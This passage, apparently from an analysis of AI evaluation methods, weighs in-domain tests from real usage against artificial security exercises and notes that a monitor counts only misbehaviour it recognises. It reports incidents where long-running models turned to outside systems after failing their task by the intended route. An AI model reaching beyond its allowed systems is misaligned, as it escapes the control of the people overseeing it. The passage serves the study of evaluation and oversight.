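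This is much closer to an in-domain test than an impossible security exercise is, because the mix of tasks came from real use. The vehicle company could do the same with its engineers' old fault reports. However, OpenAI's tasks came from its own staff, whose work differs from that of outside customers, and the count includes only misbehaviour that the monitor recognised. Each test also covered only the final turn of a conversation, whereas the models in Anthropic's incidents had worked for 10 to 34 hours. In at least two of those incidents, the model turned to outside systems only after failing to complete its task by the intended route.
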